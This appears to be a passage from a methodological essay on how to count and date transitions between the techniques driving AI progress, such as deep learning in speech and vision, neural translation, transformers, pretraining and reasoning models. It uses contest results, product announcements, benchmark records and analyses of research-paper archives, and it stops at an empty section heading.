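Nobody publishes sales figures for techniques, so anyone counting drivers needs a substitute. Shares of papers are the easiest to collect, but they measure attention. Shares of deployed systems are closest to the original rule, but companies rarely disclose them. Shares of record-setting benchmark results are public and give some evidence of progress, although they cover only the leading systems. These measures can give different answers. Anderson and Tushman expected a design not to be at the frontier of performance when it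 became dominant. Record-setting results are probably the best of the three for counting what drives progress.

A four-year minimum may be too long for a field that moves this fast. It would exclude a technique that led for three years, and it would leave every transition since late 2022 unconfirmed. Two consecutive calendar years seem a reasonable compromise, as long as whoever is counting repeats the count with four years to see what changes.

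### How finer categories add transitions

Many of the techniques on the published lists fit inside one another, from neural networks, the broadest category, to reasoning models, the narrowest. A rough history of language systems since 2000 shows how the count grows as the categories get narrower. This count does not yet apply the minimum duration.

| Finest category in use | Sequence of leading techniques | Switches |
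|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | other methods, neural networks | 1 |
| Deep learning | other methods, deep networks | 1 |
| Transformers | other methods, LSTMs and similar networks, transformers | 2 |
| Pretrained language models | other methods, LSTMs and similar networks, transformers trained for one task, pretrained transformers | 3 |
| Reasoning models | the same four, then reasoning models | 4 |

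People who agree on every fact can therefore count one to four switches. Adding deep learning as a category doesn't change the count, because shallow neural networks never led language processing in these years. It might change the count in a history that began in the 1950s, when neural networks were shallow.

The counts also depend on the minimum duration. The transformer appeared in 2017, and the first well-known pretrained transformers, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, followed in 2018. Transformers trained for a single task therefore led only briefly. A two-year minimum would probably remove that stage and reduce the last two counts to two and three.

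The categories can be narrower still. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct, the dominant paradigm for training reasoning models after pretraining. It also calls group relative policy optimisation the standard algorithm for this. Both claims may be right, but they concern dominance within one stage of training, so a forecaster who lists them alongside "neural networks" is mixing narrow categories with a much broader one.

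Mixing levels is most misleading when the recent past gets finer categories than the distant past, because transitions then appear to speed up. Writers easily make this mistake because they remember recent changes in more detail. It may partly explain the shrinking gaps between the landmarks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Using the same categories for the whole period avoids the problem.

### A change of design is not a change of pace

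A new technique can become dominant without speeding up progress. New techniques often start out worse than the old ones, and people switch once the new ones are slightly better, so the best results may improve smoothly through the change. Ho and his co-authors tested whether algorithmic progress in language models sped up at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017 and didn't think the overall evidence for a drastic speed-up was strong, even though the transformer took over during those years.

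A speed-up is a good reason to look for a new driver, but it shouldn't count as one, because the pace can also change while the design stays the same, for instance when companies buy more chips. In 2024 both the pace and the design changed, but apparently at different times. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth in METR's measure to February or March, at least six months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and finds that several models without reasoning training fit the faster trend.

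### Are reasoning models a new driver?

The hardest recent case to classify is the use of reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they answer. *Teaching AI to reason*, an essay for general readers, describes it as a new paradigm that began in 2024. Others see it as a way of getting more out of pretraining.

Developers changed how they train the best models but kept the transformer architecture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that every model to advance the frontier in the year after September 2024 was a reasoning model, a share far above half.

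It is much less clear that reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gains since then. Gundlach and his co-authors cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but with much higher inference costs. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, it grew 16-fold in two years, so on a logarithmic scale reasoning would account for 45% of the combined gain and compute for 55%. That comparison is crude because it leaves out other improvements, including any from scaling up reinforcement learning after the first reasoning models. Patel and Han write that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, but they give no share. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on the compute used after pretraining to work out a trend.

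Data on spending are also sparse. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, whereas leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars pretraining one model. Reinforcement learning therefore started as a small share of spending. By November 2025 Sutskever had heard that companies were using more compute for it than for pretraining. But *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written a few months later, expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 "once RL makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending", which implies that it didn't yet. The share may differ between companies, and no laboratory's accounts are available to check.

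Researchers have also argued about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training and found that the original models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on.

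The usual test gives each model many attempts at a problem and counts a success if any attempt is right. Suppose an original model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained one always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80% and the original about 5%. With a hundred attempts, the original solves about 99% and the trained model still solves 80%. On this test, the training made the model more reliable without extending what it could do.

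*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite. It presents theory and experiments in which reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at small steps it can already do, and the model then combines them into longer chains of reasoning that it didn't produce before. This could happen because success rates multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a chain of thirty steps about once in 44,000 attempts, while at 95% per step it succeeds more than once in five. Whether the longer chain was "already there" in the original model therefore depends partly on how many attempts one allows. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that the right kind of reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting point.

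Even if that is right, reinforcement learning relies on pretraining, because a model that never finds a correct answer earns no reward to learn from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, says that reinforcement learning started to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. He therefore regards it as substantially a breakthrough in data. This is a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning has replaced pretraining, but a weaker reason to deny that it is a driver, since new techniques usually depend on older ones, as pretraining does on neural networks.

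Pretraining could also recover some of its lost share. Many people saw OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a sign that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over.

The dispute about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities matters more for predicting how far the method can go than for counting transitions. If a model used to find an answer once in a hundred attempts and now finds it nearly every time, that is progress and should be credited to whatever produced it.

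A count by architecture should therefore record no transition, while a count by training method should record a provisional one. Under the two-year rule, that transition would become final at the end of 2026 if reasoning models set most of the records in both 2025 and 2026. Under the four-year rule, it could not become final before the end of 2028. Recording a transition in a count by source of training signal requires evidence that reinforcement learning has produced most of the gains or used most of the training compute, and nobody has published that evidence yet.

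### A coding rule for two people

The following rule is for counting changes in training method within one domain. It is meant to be definite enough for two people to apply independently.

1. Before collecting any dates, choose the domain, the period and the benchmarks.
2. For each calendar year, list the systems that set a new best result on any of these benchmarks. Count each system once, and skip years with fewer than five systems.
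3. Put each system into one of five categories: hand-written rules; statistical learning without neural networks; neural networks trained separately for each task; neural networks pretrained on general data; and pretrained networks with further reinforcement learning to make them reason before answering. If a system fits more than one, use the last that fits.
4. Call a category dominant when it has more than half of the systems in two successive years, not counting skipped years. It stays dominant until another category qualifies.
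5. Record a transition whenever a new category takes over. The first dominant category in the period is not a transition.
6. Leave out the current year until it ends. If a category has a majority in only the latest complete year, mark the transition as provisional.
7. Do not count changes in speed, funding or enthusiasm.
8. Write down the source for every decision, including the doubtful ones.

Using the last category that fits makes decisions easy to repeat, but it credits the whole result to the newest step in training. The coders should therefore repeat the count with the last two categories merged, which removes the disputed transition to reasoning models, and again with four years instead of two.

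The coders should first measure agreement on individual systems, because there will be far more systems than transitions. Suppose two coders each decide whether 50 systems belong in the reasoning category. They agree that 20 belong and 20 don't, and each includes five that the other rejects. Both count 25 systems in the category, even though they disagree about ten.

They agree on 80% of the systems, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

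κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Since each coder says yes half the time, they would agree on 50% of the systems by chance. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common target is 0.8, so this pair should find out which words in the rule they read differently and rewrite those words. They should then test the new version on a domain that neither has coded, since they know each other's answers for the first one.

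There are too few transitions for kappa to mean much, so the coders should list the transitions they both found and those only one of them found. If their counts still differ, they should publish both.

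## Dating a transition by first result, adoption or benchmark dominance

Two coders who agree that a transition happened can still date it years apart, because a new driver usually beats the old one in a comparison well before most people use it. The first-result date is when the new driver first beat or clearly matched the old one. The adoption date is when a stated share of researchers or deployed systems had switched to it, and the benchmark-dominance date is when it took the top benchmark results and kept them. The lag is the time from the first-result date to either of the later dates.

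Speech recognition is a convenient example because the people involved wrote down what happened. For about thirty years, most recognisers combined a hidden Markov model, which tracked the order of the sounds, with a Gaussian mixture model, which scored how well each snippet of audio matched a particular sound. Deep networks replaced the Gaussian mixture model first.

### Finding the first result

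To set this date, a counter looks for a published comparison of the new approach with the best available version of the old one on the same test. The counter then works backwards until no earlier paper meets this standard.

In speech recognition, the first result is usually traced to a 2009 workshop, where researchers presented a network with up to eight hidden layers. They had tested it on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences used to measure how well a system recognises individual sounds. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the result as only slightly better than that of the best single system at the time.

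A narrow win leaves the comparison open to dispute. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) lists the TIMIT error rates of a dozen systems. A well-tuned Gaussian mixture system, the older approach, had an error rate of 21.7%, which was better than a six-layer network's 22.4% but worse than the 20.7% of an eight-layer network that used a different form of audio input.

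Someone who wants a clearer win on a realistic task would probably date the transition to 2010. Knies (2012), in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, reports that Dong Yu of Microsoft presented a paper on deep networks for large-vocabulary speech recognition in October of that year. On spoken searches from mobile phones, this method got 69.6% of sentences right, compared with 63.8% for a strong Gaussian mixture system.

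Earlier work by other researchers can move the date of a first result back by decades. In the slides for a keynote talk, Microsoft (2014) lists papers on neural speech recognition from 1987 and 1989. Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, also places the first proofs of concept in the late 1980s, followed by a "20-year dry-spell". Starting from 1989 instead of 2009 would lengthen the lag to the first products from 3 years to 23. These early networks were shallow, so a count at the level of "deep learning" can exclude them, but a count at the level of "neural networks" can't exclude them for that reason. Since nearly every technique has ancestors, whoever is counting needs a rule for how far back to go, such as requiring a win over the best established system on a test that several laboratories used.

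Nobody could have known in 2009 that a transition had started. The deep network had narrowly beaten the hidden trajectory model, which was itself a recent alternative to the standard method. If speech researchers had adopted that model instead, histories would now date the transition to its first good score on TIMIT. Approaches that won once and then faded don't appear on lists of transitions, so a first result marks the start of one only because of what happens later. By early 2012, about three years after the result, three research groups had together succeeded on five larger speech tasks, and someone counting transitions could have chosen 2009 with some confidence.

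### Measuring adoption

For an adoption date, the counter decides whose behaviour to measure and what share is enough, then looks for a figure for each year.

Contest entries are the easiest source. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning system in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the contest's organisers, reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, and that almost all teams used them in 2014. The transition therefore dates to 2013 if the threshold is one half, and to 2014 if it is "almost all". The date may also depend on whether one counts entries or teams. In 2014, 36 teams submitted 123 entries, an average of more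 than three each, so counting entries gives more weight to teams that submitted more.

The equivalent figures for translation come from WMT, a yearly contest for translation systems. *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020) reports, citing an earlier work, that only one entry was neural in 2015 and all were in 2017. Neural systems must have first become the majority in 2016 or 2017, but these two figures can't show which year.

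Adoption dates can differ between products, even within one company. On 14 June 2012, Knies announced that Microsoft had put deep networks into its service for indexing audio and video, and called it the first commercial product to use them for speech recognition. That August, Vanhoucke wrote that people who spoke to a phone with the latest version of Android were probably talking to a neural network. Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, also date the change in Google's voice search to 2012. But Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, explains that the company's voicemail transcription used Gaussian mixtures until engineers rebuilt it, an improvement Google announced in 2015.

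Companies may also disagree about who was first. Beaufays says that a more advanced type of network was running in Android's recogniser by May 2012, a month before Microsoft's announcement. This date may be a mistake, since Vanhoucke's post links the change to the Android release that followed. The first product is also only the start of adoption, and anyone who dated the transition by adoption in half of all speech products would need figures that neither company gives.

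Research papers provide longer records. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) charts the share of natural language processing papers each year that cite particular landmark papers. A citation doesn't prove use, though. The study's 26 interviewees, all researchers in the field, described a first wave of papers that apply a new method to every available task, then a second in which many papers examine its flaws. Both waves raise the citation count, but only the first is clearly adoption.

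Mixed systems are also hard to classify. In the 1990s and 2000s, some recognisers fed the output of a neural network into a Gaussian mixture model as extra information. *The speech recognition and machine translation system of IOIT for IWSLT 2013* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that combined Gaussian mixtures for recognising sounds with a neural network for predicting likely words. Coders could disagree about whether to call this system neural or traditional. The rule has to name the component that matters, which for this transition is the one that recognises sounds.

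Organisers can usually publish contest figures within months, while product figures depend on what companies choose to reveal. Compute would be the best measure of adoption for reinforcement learning, but no laboratory publishes how it divides compute between pretraining and later training.

### Watching the top of a benchmark

To date a transition by benchmark dominance, the counter picks a benchmark before looking at the results and records which driver the best system used each year. The date is the year the new driver took first place, but it stays provisional until a waiting period passes without a reversal.

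Neural translation took the lead at WMT in 2016. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) report in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* that human judges ranked their systems first or joint first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. If a date becomes final only after one further contest, the 2016 date became final in 2017. Every entry was neural by then, so the statistical approach could not have won. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports that Edinburgh's systems tied for first place in 11 of 12 directions that year.

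These rankings covered only "constrained" systems, which used training data the organisers allowed. A company with more data might have had a better system of either type. Ties also complicate the dating, because a neural system and a statistical one can share first place. Anyone who requires an outright win among all systems could reasonably date the transition to 2017.

The best entry can also use a different method from most of the entries. In image classification, a deep network took first place in 2012, but deep networks became the majority of entries only in 2013. The coding rule for training methods in the last section requires more than half of record-setting systems to use a method, so one exceptional entry affects it less than it would a rule based on first place.

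For speech, a possible date is 2013, based on that year's contest at IWSLT, a workshop on spoken language translation. *Report on the 10th IWSLT Evaluation Campaign* (Cettolo, Niehues and colleagues, 2013) lists error rates from 13.5% to 27.2% for eight sites on English talks. The *Proceedings of the 10th International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation* (2013) attribute the best score to Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. Huang, Dixon and colleagues (2013) built that system by combining six subsystems, and their models included deep networks. It is hard to tell how much the deep networks contributed to the win. The entry from Pham and his co-authors at the same contest still used Gaussian mixtures. The 2013 date is cautious, because deep networks may have led on other speech tests earlier.

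A benchmark has to last long enough to show that the old driver isn't coming back. The ImageNet classification contest ran for another five years after AlexNet, which was more than enough. But the organisers retired it in 2017, when the winning error had fallen to 2.25% (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026), so it can't be used to date later changes in image classification.

More recent tests may not last long enough to date a transition. One of Gururaja's interviewees said that researchers spent about twenty years improving results on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), but interviewees described most modern benchmarks as "solved" within years or even months. If a new driver exhausts a test in eight months, nobody can observe two years of leadership on it. Anyone counting transitions then has to link several tests into one series and justify each replacement.

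### Did deep learning start in 2010 or 2012?

In Appendix D of their study of training compute, Sevilla and colleagues argue for dating the transition to 2010 rather than the usual 2012, although they call the date a guess and accept that it is open to debate. They note that AlexNet was large, was trained on graphics processors and outperformed traditional methods, then look for earlier models with some or all of these features.

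AlexNet had 60 million parameters. Sevilla and colleagues say that models at least this large had existed since the early 2000s, but their oldest example is a 2001 system by Paul Viola and Michael Jones that detects objects by combining many simple image features, not by using a neural network. A better example is a 100-million-parameter network that Rajat Raina and colleagues described in 2009. Depth wasn't new in 2012 either. Dan Cireşan and colleagues had used up to nine hidden layers in 2010, compared with AlexNet's eight by the same count.

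Researchers had proposed graphics processors for large-scale machine learning by 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006. This shows that the tools for deep learning were available, but not that deep learning had become the driver. By 2008 others had used graphics processors to train support vector machines, a technique that deep learning later displaced.

The results before AlexNet are more direct evidence about the date. In 2010 and 2011, Cireşan's group substantially improved on the best scores for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The group also won a contest for recognising traffic signs against competitors who used traditional techniques. In 2010, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat all competitors on a language task based on the Wall Street Journal.

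A new record on MNIST isn't necessarily a win over a different driver, since neural networks had done well on handwritten digits for years. The traffic sign contest is a better comparison because the losing systems used other methods. Both tasks were far less varied than ImageNet, where entrants had to sort photographs into a thousand categories.

In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop on speech recognition whose description suggested that overcoming the field's problems would require deep architectures and efficient ways to train them. Speech groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM probably reached their shared view before AlexNet won in September 2012. The article by Hinton and his co-authors presenting that view came out in November, but Deng and colleagues later recalled that it was written "more than a year" before their own 2013 paper.

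Sevilla and colleagues take this article as evidence that deep learning became the dominant view among speech researchers between 2009 and early 2012. They may be right, but the article describes its contributors as groups that had recently succeeded with deep networks. Their agreement shows that leading laboratories had changed their minds, and is weaker evidence about other speech researchers.

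The case for 2010 combines hardware availability, first results and adoption, so the disagreement with supporters of 2012 is hard to settle. 2010 is a reasonable choice if the transition starts with the first result, although speech results alone would support 2009. If the transition starts in the first year at the top of a major image benchmark, the date is 2012.

The case for 2010 as an adoption date is weak. No deep network entered the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and Microsoft and Google announced their speech products in 2012. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* quotes Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton as saying that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. Sevilla and colleagues didn't need to settle the date, because they found that either starting date gave nearly the same estimates of compute growth.

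Some people might prefer to date the transition to 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each connection in a network. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2013 that stochastic gradient descent, which makes these adjustments in small steps, had been the main method of training neural networks for over 25 years. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) attributes the slow progress of neural speech recognition in the meantime to limited computing power and data. On this account, the technique that won in 2012 already existed in the 1980s and lacked only the computing power and data to make it work.

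An invention became well known in 1986, but none of the three rules dates a transition that way. A first-result date from that period would require a neural network that at least matched the best hidden Markov model on a recognised test. Alexander Waibel and colleagues' 1989 paper on recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, is an obvious candidate. Deng and colleagues say that the networks of the time "could not significantly outperform" the standard systems, which leaves open whether some of the networks matched them. Someone who accepts the phoneme test could defend 1989 as the date for neural networks in speech, but that would not justify 1986 or a date for deep networks.

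### Three dates for six transitions

The dates for speech, images and translation come mostly from the evidence above, but translation also needs a date for its first result. The usual choice is a 2014 paper by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, which Sevilla and colleagues cite. Its network outscored a standard statistical system but not the best one, so the date can be disputed. Product announcements would put adoption in 2016, when Google described its neural translation system and the translation company SYSTRAN published *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016).

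The transformer's first result came in 2017, in the paper that introduced it. Its adoption is harder to date. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* calls ChatGPT, released in 2022, the first commercially successful project based on the transformer. Researchers had adopted the design well before that, so 2022 is only the latest possible date. Dating adoption or benchmark dominance would require counting the designs used each year in papers or leading systems.

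OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT give self-supervised pretraining a first-result date of 2018. The date could be as early as 2009, because the successful speech network was also pretrained without labels. Its developers trained one layer at a time to model the structure of the audio before they trained the network to recognise sounds. Later experiments found that this stage was unnecessary when there was enough labelled data, so it is doubtful that pretraining drove the progress in speech. Adoption came by 2023 at the latest, since the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed between November 2022 and May 2023 often named pretrained models as the latest major shift in method.

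The first result for reinforcement-trained reasoning dates to 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The provisional date for benchmark dominance is also 2024, because reasoning models set every new high in the following year. The only adoption date based on compute relies on a second-hand remark Sutskever made in November 2025. Whether these models count as a new driver depends on the definitions in the last section.

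In the table, an asterisk marks a disputed date and "open" marks one that still needs a count.

| Transition | First result | Adoption | Benchmark dominance | Lag to adoption | Lag to dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in speech recognition | 2009*, Deng and colleagues | 2012*, a leading product, Sak and colleagues | 2013*, Huang and colleagues | 3 years | 4 years |
| Deep learning in image classification | 2010*, Sevilla and colleagues | 2013, most entries, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* | 2012, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* | 3 years | 2 years |
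| Neural machine translation | 2014*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le | 2016 or 2017*, most entries, *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* | 2016*, Sennrich and colleagues | 2 or 3 years | 2 years |
| Transformer in language processing | 2017, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* | By 2022*, one product, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* | Open | At most 5 years | Open |
| Self-supervised pretraining | 2018*, GPT and BERT | By 2023*, interviews, Gururaja and colleagues | Open | At most 5 years | Open |
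| Reinforcement-trained reasoning | 2024, Ge and colleagues | 2025*, compute, Sutskever | 2024*, provisional, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year | 0 years |

The three dates don't always come in the same order. In image classification, the best entry switched methods a year before most entries did, probably because competitors needed time to copy it. In speech, deep networks reached products before the cautious date for benchmark dominance. Someone who knows only the date of adoption or only the date of benchmark dominance therefore can't assume that the other came later.

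### Have the lags become shorter?

The lags to benchmark dominance appear to have shortened, but this could easily be chance. Four of the transitions have such a lag, and in order of first result the lags are four, two, two and zero years. These numbers have twelve distinct arrangements, only one of which never rises, so the probability of getting it by chance is about 8%. Without the provisional case of reasoning models, the remaining lags are four, two and two, which have three possible arrangements, so the probability is a third.

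The pattern also depends on disputed dates. If AlexNet counts as the first result for image classification, the field's lag to dominance falls from two years to zero, and the sequence becomes four, zero, two and zero. The lags are also counted in calendar years, so one listed as two years could be anything from just over one year to just under three.

Recent lags are bound to look short, because slower transitions haven't finished yet. By October 2026, a driver whose first result came in September 2024 has had about two years to become dominant. A driver from the same month that will take six years isn't in the table, and people may not have noticed it yet. It is fairer to check which older transitions had also reached dominance within two years. According to the table, image classification and translation had, but speech recognition hadn't, so reasoning models look less exceptional beside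 the first two.

The lags to adoption show no clear trend. They are about three years for each of the first three transitions, at most five for the next two and perhaps one for reasoning models. The available evidence varied by row, from contest entries to a remark about compute, so differences between rows may come from the measures alone.

Future lags could still plausibly be shorter. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Laboratories now have the computers, so they could scale up a new paradigm quickly. The history of speech recognition fits part of this argument. Deng and colleagues recall that training was so slow, even on graphics processors, that researchers couldn't run the experiments needed to find out why their method worked.

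More compute wouldn't have removed every delay, however. Google's engineers had too little suitable data to rebuild voicemail transcription, so they asked users to donate messages. They also had to fix a recogniser that sometimes skipped whole stretches of audio. Reasoning models required less of this work because developers could add a training stage to existing models. A driver that requires a new design and new data might take longer.

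The quick turnover of benchmarks could also shorten the measured lag to dominance even if researchers switch no faster. A new driver may take the lead on a test only a few months old, and models may saturate the test before anyone improves the older approach enough to compete. Until someone fills the open cells and adds more domains, the six cases better support a rough range of zero to four years for benchmark dominance than a forecast of ever shorter lags.

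## Finding transitions in research papers and trend data

All the transitions dated so far came from existing lists. People tend to remember famous and recent changes, so anyone counting transitions should also search data collected without a list in mind. Two sources of such data are research papers and measured trends, such as the growth of training compute.

### Epochs in an archive of papers

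Much of this work uses the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers in computational linguistics and natural language processing. Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012) studied its papers from 1980 to 2008 in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*. They used a program to sort the papers into topics, then tracked which topics the same authors worked on. They define an epoch as a run of years in which the overlaps in authorship between topics stayed stable and differed from those of other periods.

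They found four epochs, with three boundaries between them, in 29 years. The first epoch ended in 1988. The next was the period of MUC and ATIS, two series of US government-sponsored evaluations in which research groups tested their systems on shared tasks. The 1988 boundary matches the analysis Church cites, which dates the start of the move to statistical methods to that year. The two analyses may have used many of the same papers, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

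An epoch of this kind describes who worked on what. A government programme can bring together researchers from separate topics without changing anyone's technique, so a boundary between epochs is only a possible driver transition.

Topics can also change so gradually that there is no boundary to find. Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Inspector*, studied papers from 2020 to 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. To separate what papers contribute from what they merely mention, they had a language model rewrite each abstract as a few short claims about the paper's contribution, then grouped similar claims into 80 clusters. A word count, by contrast, could count a paper on reasoning in large language models as being about parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) because its introduction mentions parsing. Three annotators judged between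 90% and 98% of a sample of the claims to be good.

The share of papers that contributed something on parsing was 5.1% in 2020, then 3.2%, 1.6%, 1.6%, 0.8%, and 0.1% in 2025. The decline is clear, but it would be hard to defend any one of those years as its date. The direction of the 15 main shifts was fairly robust. When Karimov and colleagues tried nine other ways of representing the text, each preserved the direction of at least 11.

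About 36% of the claims didn't fit any cluster. In 2025 the figure was 42%, probably because the newest ideas hadn't yet become recurring topics. The method is therefore weakest for the latest changes, which forecasters care about most.

In machine translation, dates from texts differ from the date given by contest results. Neural systems took the lead at the WMT contest in 2016. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) charts phrases in paper titles, where "statistical machine translation" rose in the early 2000s, then fell as "neural machine translation" rose. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) lists 2,910 changes in what words meant to language researchers, and dates the technical sense of "attention", a way for neural networks to weight different parts of their input, to about 2015. *DTECT* (2025) puts the peak of interest in "nmt", short for neural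 machine translation, in 2018. The texts suggest a date about one year before the contest result if we use "attention", or two years after it if we use the peak of "nmt". A peak is a poor way to date a transition, because researchers may stop naming a method once everyone uses it.

### Which methods drove the changes?

Topic counts can show that a field changed without showing why. Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, tried to identify the causes for 16 language tasks, including translation and question answering. They proceeded in four steps:

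1. They used software to tag the tasks, methods, datasets and evaluation metrics mentioned in 55,366 papers from 1979 to 2022.
2. For each task, they calculated how quickly its share of papers rose or fell.
3. They measured how much each method, dataset, metric or related task changed in how often it appeared in the same sentence as the task.
4. They ran a causal discovery algorithm to find which of these quantities influenced which, then estimated the size of each effect.

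The algorithm assumes that effects are linear and that random variation doesn't follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, an analyst can tell cause from effect by subtracting one variable's influence from the other and checking whether the remainder still depends on the first variable. It does if the first variable is the effect, but not if it is the cause.

Pramanick and colleagues had good reason to go beyond simple association. They found that the term most closely associated with machine translation was "accuracy", a metric that researchers use for all sorts of tasks.

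Recurrent neural networks (the family that includes LSTMs) were the main driver in language modelling from 2003 to 2017, and transformers were the main driver from 2018 to 2022. Five of the 16 tasks had a method as their main driver in both periods, and the method changed in all five. But in the later period, a method was the main driver for only eight tasks, and a dataset or a related task was the main driver for the rest.

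Pramanick and colleagues chose the periods beforehand to fit their own view of the field's history, so the dates of these changes are not findings. Their analysis dates the takeover by transformers to the end of 2017 because a period ends there. The period from 2003 to 2017 includes the rise of statistical translation and its replacement by neural systems, so that replacement can't appear as a boundary between periods.

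The estimated effects are also very close. For machine translation from 2018 to 2022, they were 0.2515 for transformers, 0.2507 for a metric called METEOR and 0.2503 for the related task of language generation. A small tagging error could change which one ranks first, and the taggers scored only 0.77 and 0.78 out of 1 on test data, even with credit for partial matches.

Speech recognition is a useful check because its history is well documented. The analysis identifies hidden Markov models as the main driver until 2002 and machine translation, a related task, from 2003 onwards. It misses deep networks, although they transformed speech recognition between 2009 and 2013. One likely reason is that speech researchers publish much of their work at other conferences.

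The analysis would be more useful for detecting transitions if someone ran it on short, overlapping periods and noted when the leading method changed. Pramanick and colleagues say it can handle intervals as short as a year, but they warn that causal algorithms need a lot of data, so it may not suit new or small research areas. Measuring when researchers give up a method would also help, since a transition requires the old driver to lose its place. *Identifying Causal Influences on Publication Trends and Behavior* (Glenski and Volkova, 2021), an earlier causal analysis of the same research community, included retirement as well as adoption.

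A study of "paradigm shifts" may also count something other than driver transitions. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) tracked a set of tasks from 2012 to 2021 and concluded that shifts were becoming more frequent, especially after pretrained language models appeared. In that paper, a paradigm is a way of posing a task, such as labelling each word or generating a new text. Researchers recast many tasks to suit the pretrained models, so one change of driver produced many shifts. A forecaster who treated the frequency of these shifts as the rate of driver transitions would count the same change many times.

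### When a word changes its meaning

Word counts can miss a change if researchers use an old name for something new. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, examined 7,650 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2023. The share that mentioned language models rose from 35% to 84%, by roughly five percentage points per conference, with no sudden change.

Meanwhile, the models that researchers meant by the term changed substantially. At EMNLP 2020, BERT and models based on it accounted for 55% of all mentions of specific models, and recurrent networks for 20%. At EMNLP 2023, GPT models led with 30%, followed by the BERT family with 25%, while recurrent networks had 2%. Zhu and Rzeszotarski also calculated that the mix of models at conferences three years apart overlapped by only 24% to 31%.

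A more detailed word count shows part of this change. In 2020 the average paper used the general terms 4.29 times. If usage had grown only because more papers mentioned language models, the average would have risen in proportion to their share, to about 10.3 by the end of 2023. Predictions made this way stayed within 10% of actual usage through 2021. Usage then rose much faster, reaching about 28 uses per paper by the end of 2023, 168% above the prediction.

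The timing also depends on which papers one reads. Among the quarter of language-model papers that used the general terms most, the BERT family's share of model mentions fell from 56% to 19% between 2020 and 2023. Among the quarter that used them least, the share stayed above 40%. Sampling only the first group, the papers most concerned with language models, would therefore show a rapid switch that might not appear in the second.

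Whether the move from BERT to GPT counts as a driver transition depends on how detailed the classification is. Both are pretrained transformers, so the coding rule for training methods would not record a transition. GPT's 30% is also less than a majority. The phrase "language model" covers both, but a finer count that separated models developers adapt to each task from general models that follow written instructions should include the move.

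Counts of the term "reinforcement learning" have a similar problem. Hao's counts rose with interest in programs such as AlphaGo, but a count extended to 2026 would also include uses of the term for training reasoning models.

### Asking the researchers

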